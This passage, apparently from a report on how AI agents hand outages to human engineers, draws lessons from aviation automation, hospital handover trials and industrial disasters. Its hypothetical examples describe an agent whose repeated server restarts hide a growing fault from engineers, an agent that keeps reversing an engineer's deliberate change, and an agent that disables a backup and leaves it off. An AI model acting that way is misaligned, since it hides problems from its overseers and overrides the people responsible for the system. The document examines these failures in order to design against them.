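Überlingen is a single accident, in which the automation worked as designed. Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents in a wider study, *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (2025), which Woods (2025) summarises in *Risks Out-of-Control When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. The researchers traced what the automation did as each event developed, looked for mismatches between the situation and the roles of people and machines, and examined how those mismatches were resolved.

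They found that automated systems can constrain, counteract or overrule pilots who are trying to rescue a worsening situation. Pilots can also be unsure who, or what, has authority over a function of the aircraft. The automation can change its configuration without making the change clear to the crew, which probably explains part of this uncertainty. Difficulty managing the automation's settings can also lead to late and abrupt transfers of control.

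Some of the problems arose between automated systems. One system can hide another's fault, or compensate for it until the aircraft is in an unusual state that is even harder for the crew to recover from. The same can happen in software. Suppose a program slowly uses up a server's memory, and an agent restarts the server every twenty minutes to keep it running. Customers notice nothing and the charts look normal. When the restarts stop working, the agent pages an engineer, who takes over a fault that has been growing for hours and has to discover that the restarts were hiding it.

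Connections between systems can also defeat backups. Rayo and colleagues found that complex automation can hide links that make supposedly separate safeguards fail together. Two agents that check each other's work offer less protection than they seem to if both read the same faulty sensor or outdated log.

Woods connects these problems with a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1950 about literal-minded machines. Such a machine can't tell whether its model of the world is accurate, so it takes actions that would be right if the model were true. For example, an agent might have instructions to keep payments on the backup site. The engineer finds damaged records there and moves payments elsewhere. If nobody updates the agent's instructions, it will treat her change as a fault and reverse it. She may try again, and the agent may reverse that too. Each action is reasonable given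 the information behind it, so the agent and the engineer may not recognise the conflict quickly.

Asking the agent to explain itself may not be enough to prevent this. Woods reports a study in which an AI's explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and machines, and its help was sometimes beneficial and sometimes harmful as the difficulty of the problem varied. The engineer can't learn from an explanation what the agent's model has left out, because the explanation covers only what the model contains.

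The aviation study is limited evidence about agents. All eighteen cases were incidents or accidents, so they don't show how often automation counteracts crews on ordinary flights or how often it prevents incidents. Woods's summary doesn't give the number of cases behind each finding. A language model can plan and take a much wider range of actions than flight automation can. That could make an agent more flexible when the engineer changes her plan, but it also makes the agent's next action harder for her to predict.

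According to the study, flight crews played a central role in resolving the automation's misbehaviour by reconfiguring it. To do this, they needed to know which systems were active and how to change them as the situation worsened. Similarly, an engineer who takes over from an agent needs to know how to switch off one automatic repair without disabling the others, and how to confirm that it has stopped. The study also found that automation misbehaviour can speed up events, and that it can occur in phases of flight when crews have less time than expected to diagnose it. An engineer is therefore better off learning those controls before an outage.

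### Missing evidence on engineers and agents

There is much less evidence about how engineers and agents work together during an outage. Barnes and colleagues note that little research examines how developers interpret or override agents' decisions in the pipelines that build and release software. They also found no datasets specific to these pipelines for studying how developers and agents work together. One large dataset contains agents' code contributions, but it doesn't cover what happens when a change reaches a live service. Their paper synthesizes selected examples and is not a systematic review, so it may have missed relevant studies.

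The usual statistics wouldn't reveal the problem either. Software teams commonly measure build time, release frequency and failed releases. An agent could do well on all three while creating more work for the engineers who review its changes. Some test environments measure how agents handle cloud operations and other IT work, but Barnes and colleagues know of no standard one for release pipelines that includes approval steps and human overrides. They propose that future tests report how often people intervene, how often they override the agent, and how often the agent exceeds its permitted actions.

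Those counts would help, but they wouldn't separate the three failures. An override may mean that the engineer and the agent disagreed, or that she took over as planned. To tell the failures apart, researchers would need to record who the engineer thought was responsible for each task and compare this with the tasks assigned to the agent in its instructions and logs at that moment. They could then find duplicated and contradictory actions in the system's records.

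To identify dropped tasks, researchers studying an outage would also need a list of what somebody should have done, preferably one written before the outage began. The German investigators could identify the missing telephone notice because a manual required it.

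## What the briefing must contain, and the hospital trials that tested it

A standard briefing list makes gaps easier to notice. If the line for prohibitions is empty, the engineer can ask about it. With a free-form summary, she would have no reason to think anything was missing. Fire services and hospitals both use such lists, and most of the evidence on whether they prevent harm comes from hospitals.

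### The incident commander's list

Glendale Community College's *Unit 7*, a set of ICS training slides, lists nine topics for the outgoing commander to cover: the situation, the objectives and priorities, the current organisation, what each crew is doing, what is on order or on its way, the facilities, the communications plan, the outlook and any concerns, and an introduction to the senior staff. About half concern people and equipment, because a commander works mainly through others. A new commander who doesn't know that three fire engines are on their way may order three more.

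The written form that usually goes with the briefing, ICS 201, is shorter. FEMA's *ICS Form 201, Incident Briefing* summarises the form's contents as the situation, objectives, current actions, and resources assigned or ordered. The first page of the Kansas State Fire Marshal's *Incident Briefing (ICS 201)* has space for a map and a situation summary that doubles as a safety briefing. The first commander presents the form along with a more detailed oral briefing, according to FEMA's *ICS-201*.

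The form's box for actions puts finished, running and intended actions in one list, a weakness that matters for agents. Portland NET's *ICS Form 201 Incident Briefing V3 NET Instructions*, written for the city's emergency volunteers, tells commanders to enter current and planned actions with the time they "may or did occur". An entry such as "02:12, stop the old site" could therefore mean that somebody planned the step, ordered it, or checked that it had worked. Two fire officers standing together can clear this up in seconds, but an engineer reading a message at 02:24 may not realise that she needs to ask.

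The form also has no box for prohibited actions. A commander could mention them under hazards or problem areas. The written delegation of authority sets out the limits on the commander's powers, but it is a separate document, and an engineer who has just woken up may read only one of the two.

### SBAR and I-PASS

Hospitals often use a format called SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) suggests it as a way to standardise handovers between anaesthetists. An SBAR briefing is short enough for a phone call. A nurse might tell a doctor that a patient's blood pressure has dropped to 80, that he had bowel surgery this morning, that she thinks he is bleeding, and that she wants the doctor to come now. The format separates her interpretation, that he is bleeding, from the blood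 pressure she measured.

The paediatrician Amy Starmer and her colleagues developed a longer format, I-PASS, for junior doctors handing over at the end of a shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* divides the patient summary into a summary statement, the events that led to admission, the course of treatment so far, the current assessment and the plan.

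| What the incoming party needs | ICS briefing list | Form 201 | SBAR | I-PASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How serious it is | Within the situation | Within the situation summary | Within the situation | Illness severity |
| What has happened | Situation | Situation summary and map | Situation and background | Patient summary |
| What the outgoing party thinks is wrong | Outlook and concerns | No separate box | Assessment | Within the patient summary |
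| The aims | Objectives and priorities | Current and planned objectives | No separate field | Plan, within the patient summary |
| What to do next | Within the objectives and crew assignments | Current and planned actions, with times | Recommendation | Action list |
| Who and what is available | Organisation, crews, orders, facilities, communications and staff | Organisation and resources | No separate field | No separate field |
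| What to do if things change | Outlook and concerns | No separate box | No separate field | Contingency plans |
| Whether the receiver has understood | No separate item | No separate box | No separate field | Synthesis by the receiver |

None of the four formats has a separate place for prohibitions or for actions that are under way but unconfirmed. The hospital formats also leave out the organisation, probably because the doctors and nurses on a ward already know who works there. An engineer taking over from several agents needs something closer to the fire service's list.

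### What I-PASS adds

The severity rating comes first because a doctor takes over many patients at once. In recordings from nine hospitals that adopted I-PASS, a typical evening session covered about eleven patients at roughly two and a half minutes each. Without a rating, the incoming doctor may have to listen for nearly half an hour before learning which patient needs a visit first. Ranking matters less when an agent pages an engineer about one fault, but the rating still helps her decide whether to wake anyone else.

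A contingency plan takes the form "if this happens, do that". For example, a doctor might write that if a child's oxygen level falls below 90 per cent, the night doctor should start oxygen and call intensive care. The outgoing doctor can make this decision calmly, with a day's knowledge of the child, so the night doctor is spared a decision they might otherwise have to make alone at 4 am.

The researchers who evaluated I-PASS also gave credit for an explicit statement that there was nothing to do, or that no problems were likely. The receiver then knows that the outgoing doctor considered the question, which a blank line wouldn't show. In an agent's briefing, "no known prohibitions; checked finance's rules at 02:20" is much more useful than not mentioning prohibitions.

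Finally, the receiver summarises the briefing aloud, and the outgoing doctor corrects any mistakes. Unlike the pilots' spoken exchange, this tests whether the receiver has understood the situation. The summary works best in the receiver's own words, because someone can repeat a sentence exactly without understanding it.

### The nine-hospital study

The figures that hospitals quote in favour of better handoffs need careful reading. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* attributes 80 per cent of serious medical errors to ineffective handoffs. O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, give the same percentage for errors that involve any failure of communication between staff. The second claim is much weaker, since many such failures have nothing to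 do with a handoff.

Direct measurements are more informative. The best-known come from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), in which Starmer's team introduced I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital, they counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, then counted again for the same six calendar months. Matching the months matters because new junior doctors start each summer.

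A research nurse at each hospital searched records, orders and incident reports for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm from preventable errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
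| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent. Spoken handoffs took almost the same time as before, 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4, so longer conversations do not explain the improvement.

The study had no comparison group that kept using the old method, so anything else that made the wards safer between the two periods would look like an effect of I-PASS. Unpreventable harm, in the third row of the table, provides a partial check. It should also have fallen if the patients had been healthier in the second period or the nurses less thorough in their searches, but it barely did. New prescribing software, however, could also have reduced preventable harm without changing the rest. The hospitals started in three waves over more than two years, which makes it less likely that one outside event explains the result. A stronger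 design would start the hospitals in random order and compare those already using I-PASS with those still waiting.

The results also varied by hospital. Briefings improved at all nine, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one hospital the error rate dropped from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, while at another it rose from 22.1 to 26.0, a change that could be due to chance. If better briefings were the whole explanation, the results should have been more similar across hospitals.

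Medication errors, the most common kind, did not change significantly, while diagnostic errors fell by more than a third. This would make sense if a good briefing mainly helps the next doctor understand what is wrong with the patient.

### A bundle of changes

I-PASS also combined its list of headings with training and supervision. The hospitals gave junior doctors a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play and a computer course. They trained senior doctors to watch handoffs and give feedback, put up posters, and built the format into their record systems or word-processing templates. Because the hospitals introduced everything together, the results don't show which parts reduced the errors. Most of the reduction may have come from the headings, or from having a senior doctor listen to the handoff.

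Copying the five headings into an agent's instructions is the easiest part of this programme. A company that does this shouldn't expect a 23 per cent reduction in errors, particularly if nobody trains the engineers to summarise the briefing or checks whether they do.

### The rollout to 32 hospitals

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, tested whether the programme would work with less support and for adult patients. They chose 32 hospitals from 80 applicants. Outside mentors held monthly calls with each hospital and visited it once, but the hospitals paid for most of their own staff time. Between 2015 and 2017, 2,735 junior doctors took part.

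The share of their spoken handoffs that regularly included all five elements rose from 20 per cent before the programme to 66 per cent afterwards. The share with good if-then plans rose from 29 to 78 per cent, and the share with good summaries by the receiver rose from 31 to 83 per cent. Good plans and summaries were both uncommon before the programme, which suggests that experienced professionals tend to leave them out unless somebody insists on them.

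The doctors also reported 47 per cent less harm from bad handoffs. Major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 events per doctor per year, and minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3. This is weaker evidence than the 2014 figures because it comes from a survey rather than a search of patients' records, and only 58.6 per cent of the doctors replied. They knew they were using a method intended to reduce such harm, which could have made them report less of it. But the training might also have made them quicker to recognise a bad handoff, in which case the survey would understate the improvement.

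This study also had no comparison group, and hospitals that apply to join a safety programme are probably keener than most to improve. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that trains hospitals in handoffs, but they designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no involvement in the company did the analysis.

Better briefings don't always lead to better results for patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handoffs. They found that eight of the nine elements they tracked were still better 18 months after the training, but readmissions within 30 or 90 days had not changed significantly. Readmission rates may not be sensitive enough to show the effect of better handoffs, since most patients who return to hospital after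 an operation do so for unrelated reasons.

More recent work has extended I-PASS to new places without solving the problem of study design. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (2026) reports improvements in every element at a Sudanese teaching hospital, but it is another before-and-after audit. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (2025) raises the question of whether experienced physicians will keep using the method as junior doctors do. The same doubt applies to senior engineers, who may think a compulsory summary at 02:24 is a waste of time.

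Together, these studies give good evidence that training and a standard format make briefings more complete. The evidence that these measures reduce harm is encouraging but weaker.

### Do handovers during surgery harm patients?

There is also a dispute about whether handing over is itself dangerous. During a long operation, one anaesthetist sometimes replaces another for the rest of the operation. The replacement must learn the patient's history, the drugs already given and the state of the surgery while keeping the patient alive, so this handover resembles an outage more closely than an evening ward round does.

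The most influential evidence of harm comes from Ontario, Canada, where researchers examined the records of 313,066 adults who had major surgery between 2009 and 2015. Of these operations, 5,941 involved a complete handover. Within 30 days, 44 per cent of those patients had died, returned to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29 per cent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, including age, illnesses, urgency and the length of the operation, the gap shrank to 6.8 percentage points, or about one extra patient harmed for every fifteen handovers.

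A later study of heart surgery in Ontario, *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, also linked handovers to more deaths. After adjustment, the risk of dying within 30 days was 89 per cent higher with a handover.

A randomised trial in Germany found no such harm. Researchers at 12 centres assigned 1,817 patients, most of them seriously ill, to have either a complete handover or none. The same combined outcome of death, readmission or serious complications occurred in 30 per cent of the handover group and 33 per cent of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Within the trial's margin of error, handovers could raise that rate by at most about 1.9 percentage points, well below the 6.8 points found in Ontario.

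Much of the disagreement could be due to confounders, which are factors that make both the handover and the bad outcome more likely. Long operations are an obvious candidate, because they run past the end of a shift and also cause more complications.

Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 short operations, with complications in 10 per cent, and 1,000 long ones, with complications in 30 per cent. Anaesthetists hand over in 5 per cent of the short operations and 50 per cent of the long ones, and the handovers do no harm. The handover group then contains 50 short operations and 500 long ones. In that group 28 per cent of patients have complications, compared with 17 per cent of the other patients. Handovers look dangerous only because they happen mostly in long operations, which have more complications with or without a handover.

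O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues found this pattern in 12,111 operations at two hospitals in Atlanta. Operations with a complete handover lasted 294 minutes on average, while the others lasted 139. The table shows the odds of a bad outcome with a complete handover divided by the odds without one, so 1 means no difference.

| What the researchers adjusted for | Relative odds of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
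| Nothing | 1.89 |
| Age, sex and general health | 1.76 |
| The same, plus the length, complexity and timing of the operation | 1.12 |

The last figure could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with odds up to 31 per cent higher, so the study doesn't rule out moderate harm.

The length of the operation can't be the whole explanation, because the first Ontario study adjusted for it and still found a difference. But some confounders are harder to measure. Two operations may both last five hours, one as planned and the other because the surgeon ran into trouble in the third hour. The second is more likely to run unexpectedly past the end of a shift, and its patient is in more danger, but adjusting for total length doesn't distinguish the two. Random assignment avoids this problem because chance decides which patients have a handover.

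Zou and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias because the supervisors knew which patients they were allocating to a handover. The anaesthetists also knew they were taking part in a study, and may have briefed each other more carefully than usual. None of the centres used a standard handover protocol, so the trial can't show whether a structured briefing would have done better.

Zou and colleagues combined the trial with 13 cohort studies and concluded that handovers are generally associated with higher risk. They calculate a relative risk of 1.44 for death and complications combined. But only one of the eight studies behind that figure has an adjusted result as high as 1.44 for this outcome, and three have results below 1. An average of the adjusted results would have to be considerably lower, so the pooled figure is probably weak evidence. The German trial is better evidence on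 whether a handover causes harm, and it suggests that a planned handover between two qualified people is reasonably safe.

A company that studies its own outages could easily repeat the Ontario problem. Agents hand over the faults they can't fix, so outages with a handoff will last longer and cost more than those without one, even if every briefing is perfect. Comparing the two groups would make handoffs look harmful and might persuade managers to let agents work alone for longer.

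### A briefing from an agent to an engineer

Existing designs for agents' briefings concentrate on explaining why the agent stopped. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a second agent that watches the first and calls a person when the first gets stuck. The person receives the conversation so far, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task, and a summary of what the first agent was trying to do. The design has no separate field for actions still running or for prohibitions.

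Xu's test offers little evidence about the briefing itself. The monitored agent succeeded in 84 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent without monitoring, but only three of its 517 runs involved a handoff, and only one of those succeeded. The average run lasted about a tenth of a millisecond, too short for anyone to have read a briefing and taken over.

A better briefing for the payments outage would combine the fire service's list with the hospital formats and add what both leave out. It should separate what the agent observed from what it inferred, as SBAR does, so that the engineer knows which statements to check. It should distinguish actions the agent has confirmed from those still in progress and those it hasn't started. It should also list the causes the agent has ruled out and how it tested them, or she may spend ten minutes repeating the work.

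The briefing should name who can lift each prohibition. The agent should copy the prohibition's original wording, since a language model may soften a rule when it paraphrases. The briefing should also include the next decision, its deadline, and what will happen if the responder doesn't answer. This decision should come near the top, because she may not read to the end.

The briefing below is an illustration. The details are invented, and nobody has tested this format in a real outage.

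| Field | Illustration: the agent's briefing at 02:24 |
|---|---|
| Severity | Critical. Customers have been unable to pay since 02:12. |
| Next decision | By 02:31, decide whether to make the backup copy live. If you don't answer, payments will stay off and the agent will page the secondary engineer at 02:33. |
| Command | The agent is in command until you accept. |
| Observed | 02:08: the old site's database server began to log disk errors. 02:10: 38 per cent of payments failed. 02:23: the backup copy lacked 4,000 transactions, down from 9,000 at 02:13. |
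| Inferred | A failing disk probably caused the outage, but nobody has tested the disk. At the present rate, the copying will finish at about 02:31. |
| Done and confirmed | 02:12: stopped the old site from taking payments. The site refused a test payment at 02:13. 02:16: switched receipts and reports to the backup site. Both load correctly. |
| In flight | Copying the last transactions. Owner: the agent. You can stop this safely. Message to finance's duty manager, sent at 02:20, no reply yet. Owner: the agent. |
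| Not started | Making the backup copy live. Pointing checkout and refunds at it. The agent will do neither without your order. |
| Ruled out | A network fault: test messages passed normally between the sites at 02:11 and 02:18. A faulty software release: the log shows no releases in the past three days. |
| Binding constraints | "The old site must not take payments until finance has reconciled the night's transactions." Only finance's duty manager can lift this. |
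| If-then plans | If the copying makes no progress for two minutes, the agent will page the database specialist. If payments fail after the copy goes live, stop payments and leave the old site off. |

Before accepting command, the engineer should summarise this in her own words. Suppose she replies that the copying should finish at about 02:31, that the agent will then make the backup copy live, and that the old site stays off until finance clears it. She is wrong about the backup copy, because the agent is waiting for her order to make it live. Correcting her now takes a few seconds. If the agent doesn't, the copying will finish and each will wait for the other while customers still can't pay.

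## How open work is lost between shifts in industrial plants

A briefing contains only what the outgoing party thinks to include. At a refinery or on an oil platform, the outgoing operator may be finishing a twelve-hour shift with a dozen jobs in progress, some of which an earlier shift began. Unfinished repairs and broken safety devices are easy to leave out, and investigators found that such omissions contributed to three of the industry's best-known accidents.

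### Piper Alpha and the permit to work

The Piper Alpha oil and gas platform in the North Sea had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates out of natural gas. One pump normally ran while the other stood by. Each pump had a relief valve to protect it from excess pressure, but the valves were in a different part of the platform, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers article *Process Safety*.

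Platforms and refineries control maintenance with permits to work. A permit allows a crew to do a specific job on specific equipment and records the required precautions. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) explains that permits come from a central point on the platform, so that no job conflicts with other work in progress. When a job ended or stopped for the night, the crew's supervisor was supposed to return the permit in person to someone from operations, who was supposed to inspect the site before closing or suspending the permit.

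On 6 July 1988, pump A on the Piper Alpha oil platform was out of service for maintenance under one permit. Fitters had removed its relief valve for testing under another. No crane was available to put the valve back before the day shift ended at 18:00, so they covered the open pipework with metal plates called blind flanges. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, the supervisor found the operators deep in conversation, wrote "SUSP" (suspended) on the permit and left it on the control room desk without telling them that the job was unfinished. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history* adds that the valve's removal wasn't mentioned in the shift handover or the logs either.

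That evening, pump B stopped and the crew couldn't restart it. The night shift knew about the maintenance on pump A itself and could reverse it by reconnecting the motor. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* notes that the inquiry had little physical evidence and no surviving senior manager to question, so the next step is inferred. The crew probably started pump A, and condensate leaked from the blind flanges and ignited. The explosions and fire killed 167 men.

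Neither permit mentioned the other, and staff had probably filed one in the control room and the other in the safety office. The night shift needed to know that pump A must not run while the valve was off. Each permit accurately described only its own job, so an operator could have read the pump's entire permit without learning this. Keeping both permits in one room would have helped only if he had thought to look for the valve's permit. Lloyd's Market Association (2025) concludes that, with permits organised this way, the operators could have found out only by inspecting the equipment.

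Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, blamed both the shift handover and the way staff used the permit system, according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*. The supervisor's shortcut was normal on the platform. Supervisors often left permits on the desk at the end of a shift, and operations staff often suspended permits without inspecting the site (AIChE, 2013). The company running the platform had received few complaints about the system and took this as a sign that it worked, but a lost permit usually does no harm, so nobody complains about it.

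### Texas City

On the night of 22 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City began restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the night lead operator, working from a small control room near the equipment, filled the tower and its pipework. He then paused the startup, leaving the tower's outlet valve closed, and went home about an hour before his shift ended. He hadn't marked off the completed steps in the written procedure, which didn't cover a startup that stopped halfway.

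He gave a brief account to his supervisor and to the operator in the central control room. The logbook there had one line about the work: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." (ISOM was the unit, raff was the liquid, and to pack equipment was to fill it.) The day operator who arrived at six took this to mean that only the tower contained liquid. The colleague he relieved couldn't add much, because that colleague hadn't done the filling.

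Supervision was just as unclear. The day supervisor who knew the unit arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift. People left a morning meeting understanding that the startup would wait because the storage tanks seemed full. Nobody passed this on to the operators, and the supervisor told them to go ahead. The day operator then received rushed instructions by phone and radio about where to send the products. He took them to mean that the heavy product must not go to storage, so he kept the outlet valve closed. The lead operator thought they had been discussing the light product. At 10:47 the supervisor left for a family emergency, and nobody with experience of the unit replaced him.

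Liquid flowed into the tower for over three hours while none flowed out. The gauge measured only the bottom nine feet, and it showed the level falling slowly while the liquid rose to 158 feet. At 13:14 the tower overflowed into its pressure relief system, and six minutes later the escaping vapour exploded, killing 15 people.

Operators had reported the unreliable gauge during the maintenance month, and supervisors had postponed the repair until after the startup. But the CSB found that the crew running the startup didn't know the reading was wrong. Some of their records were also false. One supervisor signed that all the control valves worked after hearing that one didn't. A supervisor also stopped the alarm tests for lack of time and then initialled them as complete. If the box had been left blank, the day operator might have asked about the tests.

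A better handover might not have prevented the explosion. The day operator closed the outlet valve because of an instruction he received that morning, and no note from the night shift would have changed that. He might also have ignored a warning that the tower was too full, since crews had filled it beyond the gauge's range in 15 of the previous 19 startups. He had worked twelve-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. The CSB lists the handover as one of several underlying causes, alongside fatigue, poor training and outdated procedures.

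BP's Texas City refinery had no required standards for shift handovers, even though the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had set them a decade earlier. *Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (Adamson, Lardner and Miller, 1995) describes the Grangemouth standards.

### Buncefield

On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from Tank 912 at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes, describes how supervisors in the control room received fuel from three pipelines but controlled only one, the Finaline. Staff elsewhere controlled the other two, the UKOP lines, and the supervisors could not directly see whether fuel was flowing through them or how fast.

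The handover form had space only for the Finaline. Supervisors recorded the UKOP lines informally, if at all. The form also covered only the situation at the end of the shift, so it left out earlier problems that had apparently been fixed. Supervisors tried to allow 15 minutes for the handover, but the company didn't pay them for that time.

On the night of the accident, large batches of petrol were arriving through two pipelines, the Finaline and UKOP South, and the latter was filling Tank 912. The regulators found evidence that the supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. They attribute this to the handovers and to a computer display that could fully show only one tank at a time. Wilkinson and Lardner (2013) report in *Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield* that the confusion had lasted for more than one shift. Wilkinson, who worked on the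 official investigation, notes that the same supervisor took part in both of Saturday's handovers. When two people hand the same work back and forth, one can receive his own mistake back twelve hours later and take it for new information.

At 03:05 the gauge on Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot stuck while petrol was still flowing in. The tank's three level alarms relied on the same gauge, so none sounded. The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called a contractor. Nobody entered these faults in the depot's defect log, and the operations manager didn't know how often they happened. *The Buncefield Incident* (2013) says investigators had to piece the history together from shift logs, the contractor's service reports and the gauge system's own data. Each shift may have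 known about the faults it dealt with, but no supervisor had a list of all 14.

The tank also had an independent switch that should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work because a padlock was missing from its test lever. Nobody at the depot knew that the padlock mattered, so no handover could have passed this on. But the managers had the information to notice a more general danger. The gauge was unreliable and the switches were often out of action, and each problem made the other more dangerous. Nobody considered these problems together, just as nobody had considered the two permits together on Piper Alpha.

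Even a supervisor who knew which pipeline was filling the tank might have misjudged how long it would take. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in UKOP South rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. A tank expected to fill in three hours at the old rate would then fill in less than two. Wilkinson and Lardner think the handovers contributed significantly to the accident. The regulators give more weight to poor fault logging and maintenance, which seems right, because a working gauge or switch would have exposed the confusion in time.

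### What the next shift didn't hear

| Accident | What reached the next shift | What didn't | Where the missing information was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha | Pump A was out for maintenance | Its relief valve was off | On a suspended permit, probably in another room |
| Texas City | The unit contained some liquid | Which equipment was full, and which steps were complete | In the memory of an operator who had gone home |
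| Texas City | The gauge's reading | The gauge needed repair | With the supervisors who had planned the maintenance |
| Buncefield | The state of the Finaline | Which tank UKOP South was filling | In informal notes, if anywhere |
| Buncefield | The gauge seemed to work | It had stuck 14 times | Scattered across logs and service reports |

In all three accidents, the incoming shift learned the routine state of the plant but missed unfinished maintenance, faulty protections or departures from normal operation. One likely reason is that people design forms around normal operation, as they did at Buncefield. Another is that suspended work attracts no attention. Unlike a running pump, a missing valve makes no noise and does not appear on a screen. A broken alarm is silent, but so is a working one when nothing is wrong. Unless someone tells them otherwise, incoming staff will reasonably assume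 the equipment is in its usual state.

Three disasters can't establish how common this pattern is, because nobody counted the shifts on which similar information went missing and no accident followed. *Shift handover*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), offers some broader support. It says that most accidents caused by failed communication at handover involved planned maintenance, but gives no figures. *Process safety and operational integrity rely on effective shift handovers*, in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, cites one company where startups, shutdowns and changeovers took up less than 5 per cent of staff time but accounted for 40 per cent of incidents. An hour of that work therefore produced at least twelve times as many incidents as an hour of other work. Some of the difference must come from the physical danger of heating and filling equipment, which would remain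 even if every handover were perfect.

### Advice from regulators and researchers

HSE divides a handover into three parts. The outgoing staff prepare, the two sides talk, and the incoming staff cross-check what they heard as they take responsibility. A structured briefing format mainly improves the conversation. Wilkinson and Lardner argue that companies neglect preparation and cross-checking, which are equally important. On Piper Alpha, someone would have had to look at the pipework to discover the missing valve.

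HSE also tells companies to identify their riskier handovers in advance. Wilkinson and Lardner's summary of the guidance lists handovers after a long absence, between experienced and inexperienced staff, during a plant upset, when maintenance continues into the next shift, and when safety systems are overridden or unavailable. The last two conditions applied on Piper Alpha. At Buncefield, one of the supervisors in the preceding handovers had worked independently for only six weeks. Companies can easily recognise most of these conditions beforehand and give such handovers more time.

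Much of this advice goes back to a literature review that the psychologist Ronny Lardner wrote for HSE in 1996. According to a summary by his consultancy, the Keil Centre, the review recommends that companies give handover a high priority, write procedures for it, select and train shift workers for communication skills, rely more on written communication, and allow longer handovers after longer absences. It also recommends planning maintenance to finish within one shift where possible, so that it doesn't have to be handed over. On Piper Alpha, the fitters could have worked overtime to refit the valve, but they suspended the job instead.

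The Piper Alpha permit was a written record, so writing things down isn't enough by itself. HSE therefore wants handovers to be face to face, with spoken and written information and a chance to ask questions. Step Change in Safety's offshore industry guidance, *Human Factors in Critical Communications*, recommends that permit procedures cover permits carried over between shifts, equipment that crews have isolated, and safety systems they have overridden or inhibited.

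Little research supports this advice. Wilkinson and Lardner found little original work since Lardner's unpublished master's thesis of 1992, and they report that guidance for hospitals, aircraft maintenance and spaceflight draws heavily on that thesis. The agreement between these fields is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. *Effective Shift Handover*, by Plocher, Yin and colleagues, provides some experimental support. In their experiment, refinery staff understood the plant better with a structured checklist log than with a looser one. Several of the researchers worked for Honeywell, which sells control systems to refineries.

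Wilkinson and Lardner think the main problem is that companies don't follow existing advice. HSE (2022) gives some support for this. It reports that an analysis of incidents up to 2014 still found failings in shift handovers and permits to work, more than twenty years after Cullen's inquiry.

### A record attached to the equipment

None of these accidents involved an AI agent, so any lesson for agents is an inference. The most useful lesson is probably that an agent should keep an up-to-date list of disabled safeguards and unfinished work, and attach each entry to the equipment it affects. Recording them only in a log of the agent's own task would work less well, because people stop reading that log when the task ends.

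Suppose the agent is moving the payments database and turns off the nightly backup to speed up the copying. It mentions this to the engineer at 02:24. By 04:00 the agent has finished the move and closed its task, but nobody has turned the backup back on. Two nights later, another agent deletes old records to free disk space, assuming it can restore them from the previous night's backup. It has no reason to read the log of a finished database move, just as the night shift on Piper Alpha had no reason to look for a valve's permit.

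If a record were attached to the database, the second agent would see this entry before deleting anything: "Nightly backup off since 02:14. Turned off to speed up copying. Turn on when copying finishes. Do not delete records until a new backup succeeds." The entry should name someone responsible for turning the backup back on and appear on any other system that relies on that backup. It should stay open until somebody confirms that the backup works, even if the original task has closed.

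The list should include faults that keep returning after they seem fixed, such as a memory fault that an agent temporarily clears by restarting the server. Each restart may seem to solve the problem, as freeing the stuck gauge did each time at Buncefield. A running count of restarts on the server's record would show the next engineer that the fault is still there.

Software is easier to check than a refinery, because a program can look every few minutes at whether each backup and alarm is switched on and compare the results with the list. This would catch some forgotten entries and some false ones, such as the alarm tests that a supervisor initialled at Texas City. It would also help when the engineer and the agent hand the same system back and forth, because they would check their shared beliefs against the system itself. But a safeguard can be switched on and still fail, so important ones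 need a real test, such as restoring a file from the backup.

The list of open work has to stay short, or people will stop reading it. Wilkinson and Lardner warn that unnecessary information devalues a handover, so the list should leave out everything that is working normally. The list is only a warning, so a system that must refuse a dangerous command also needs a lock.

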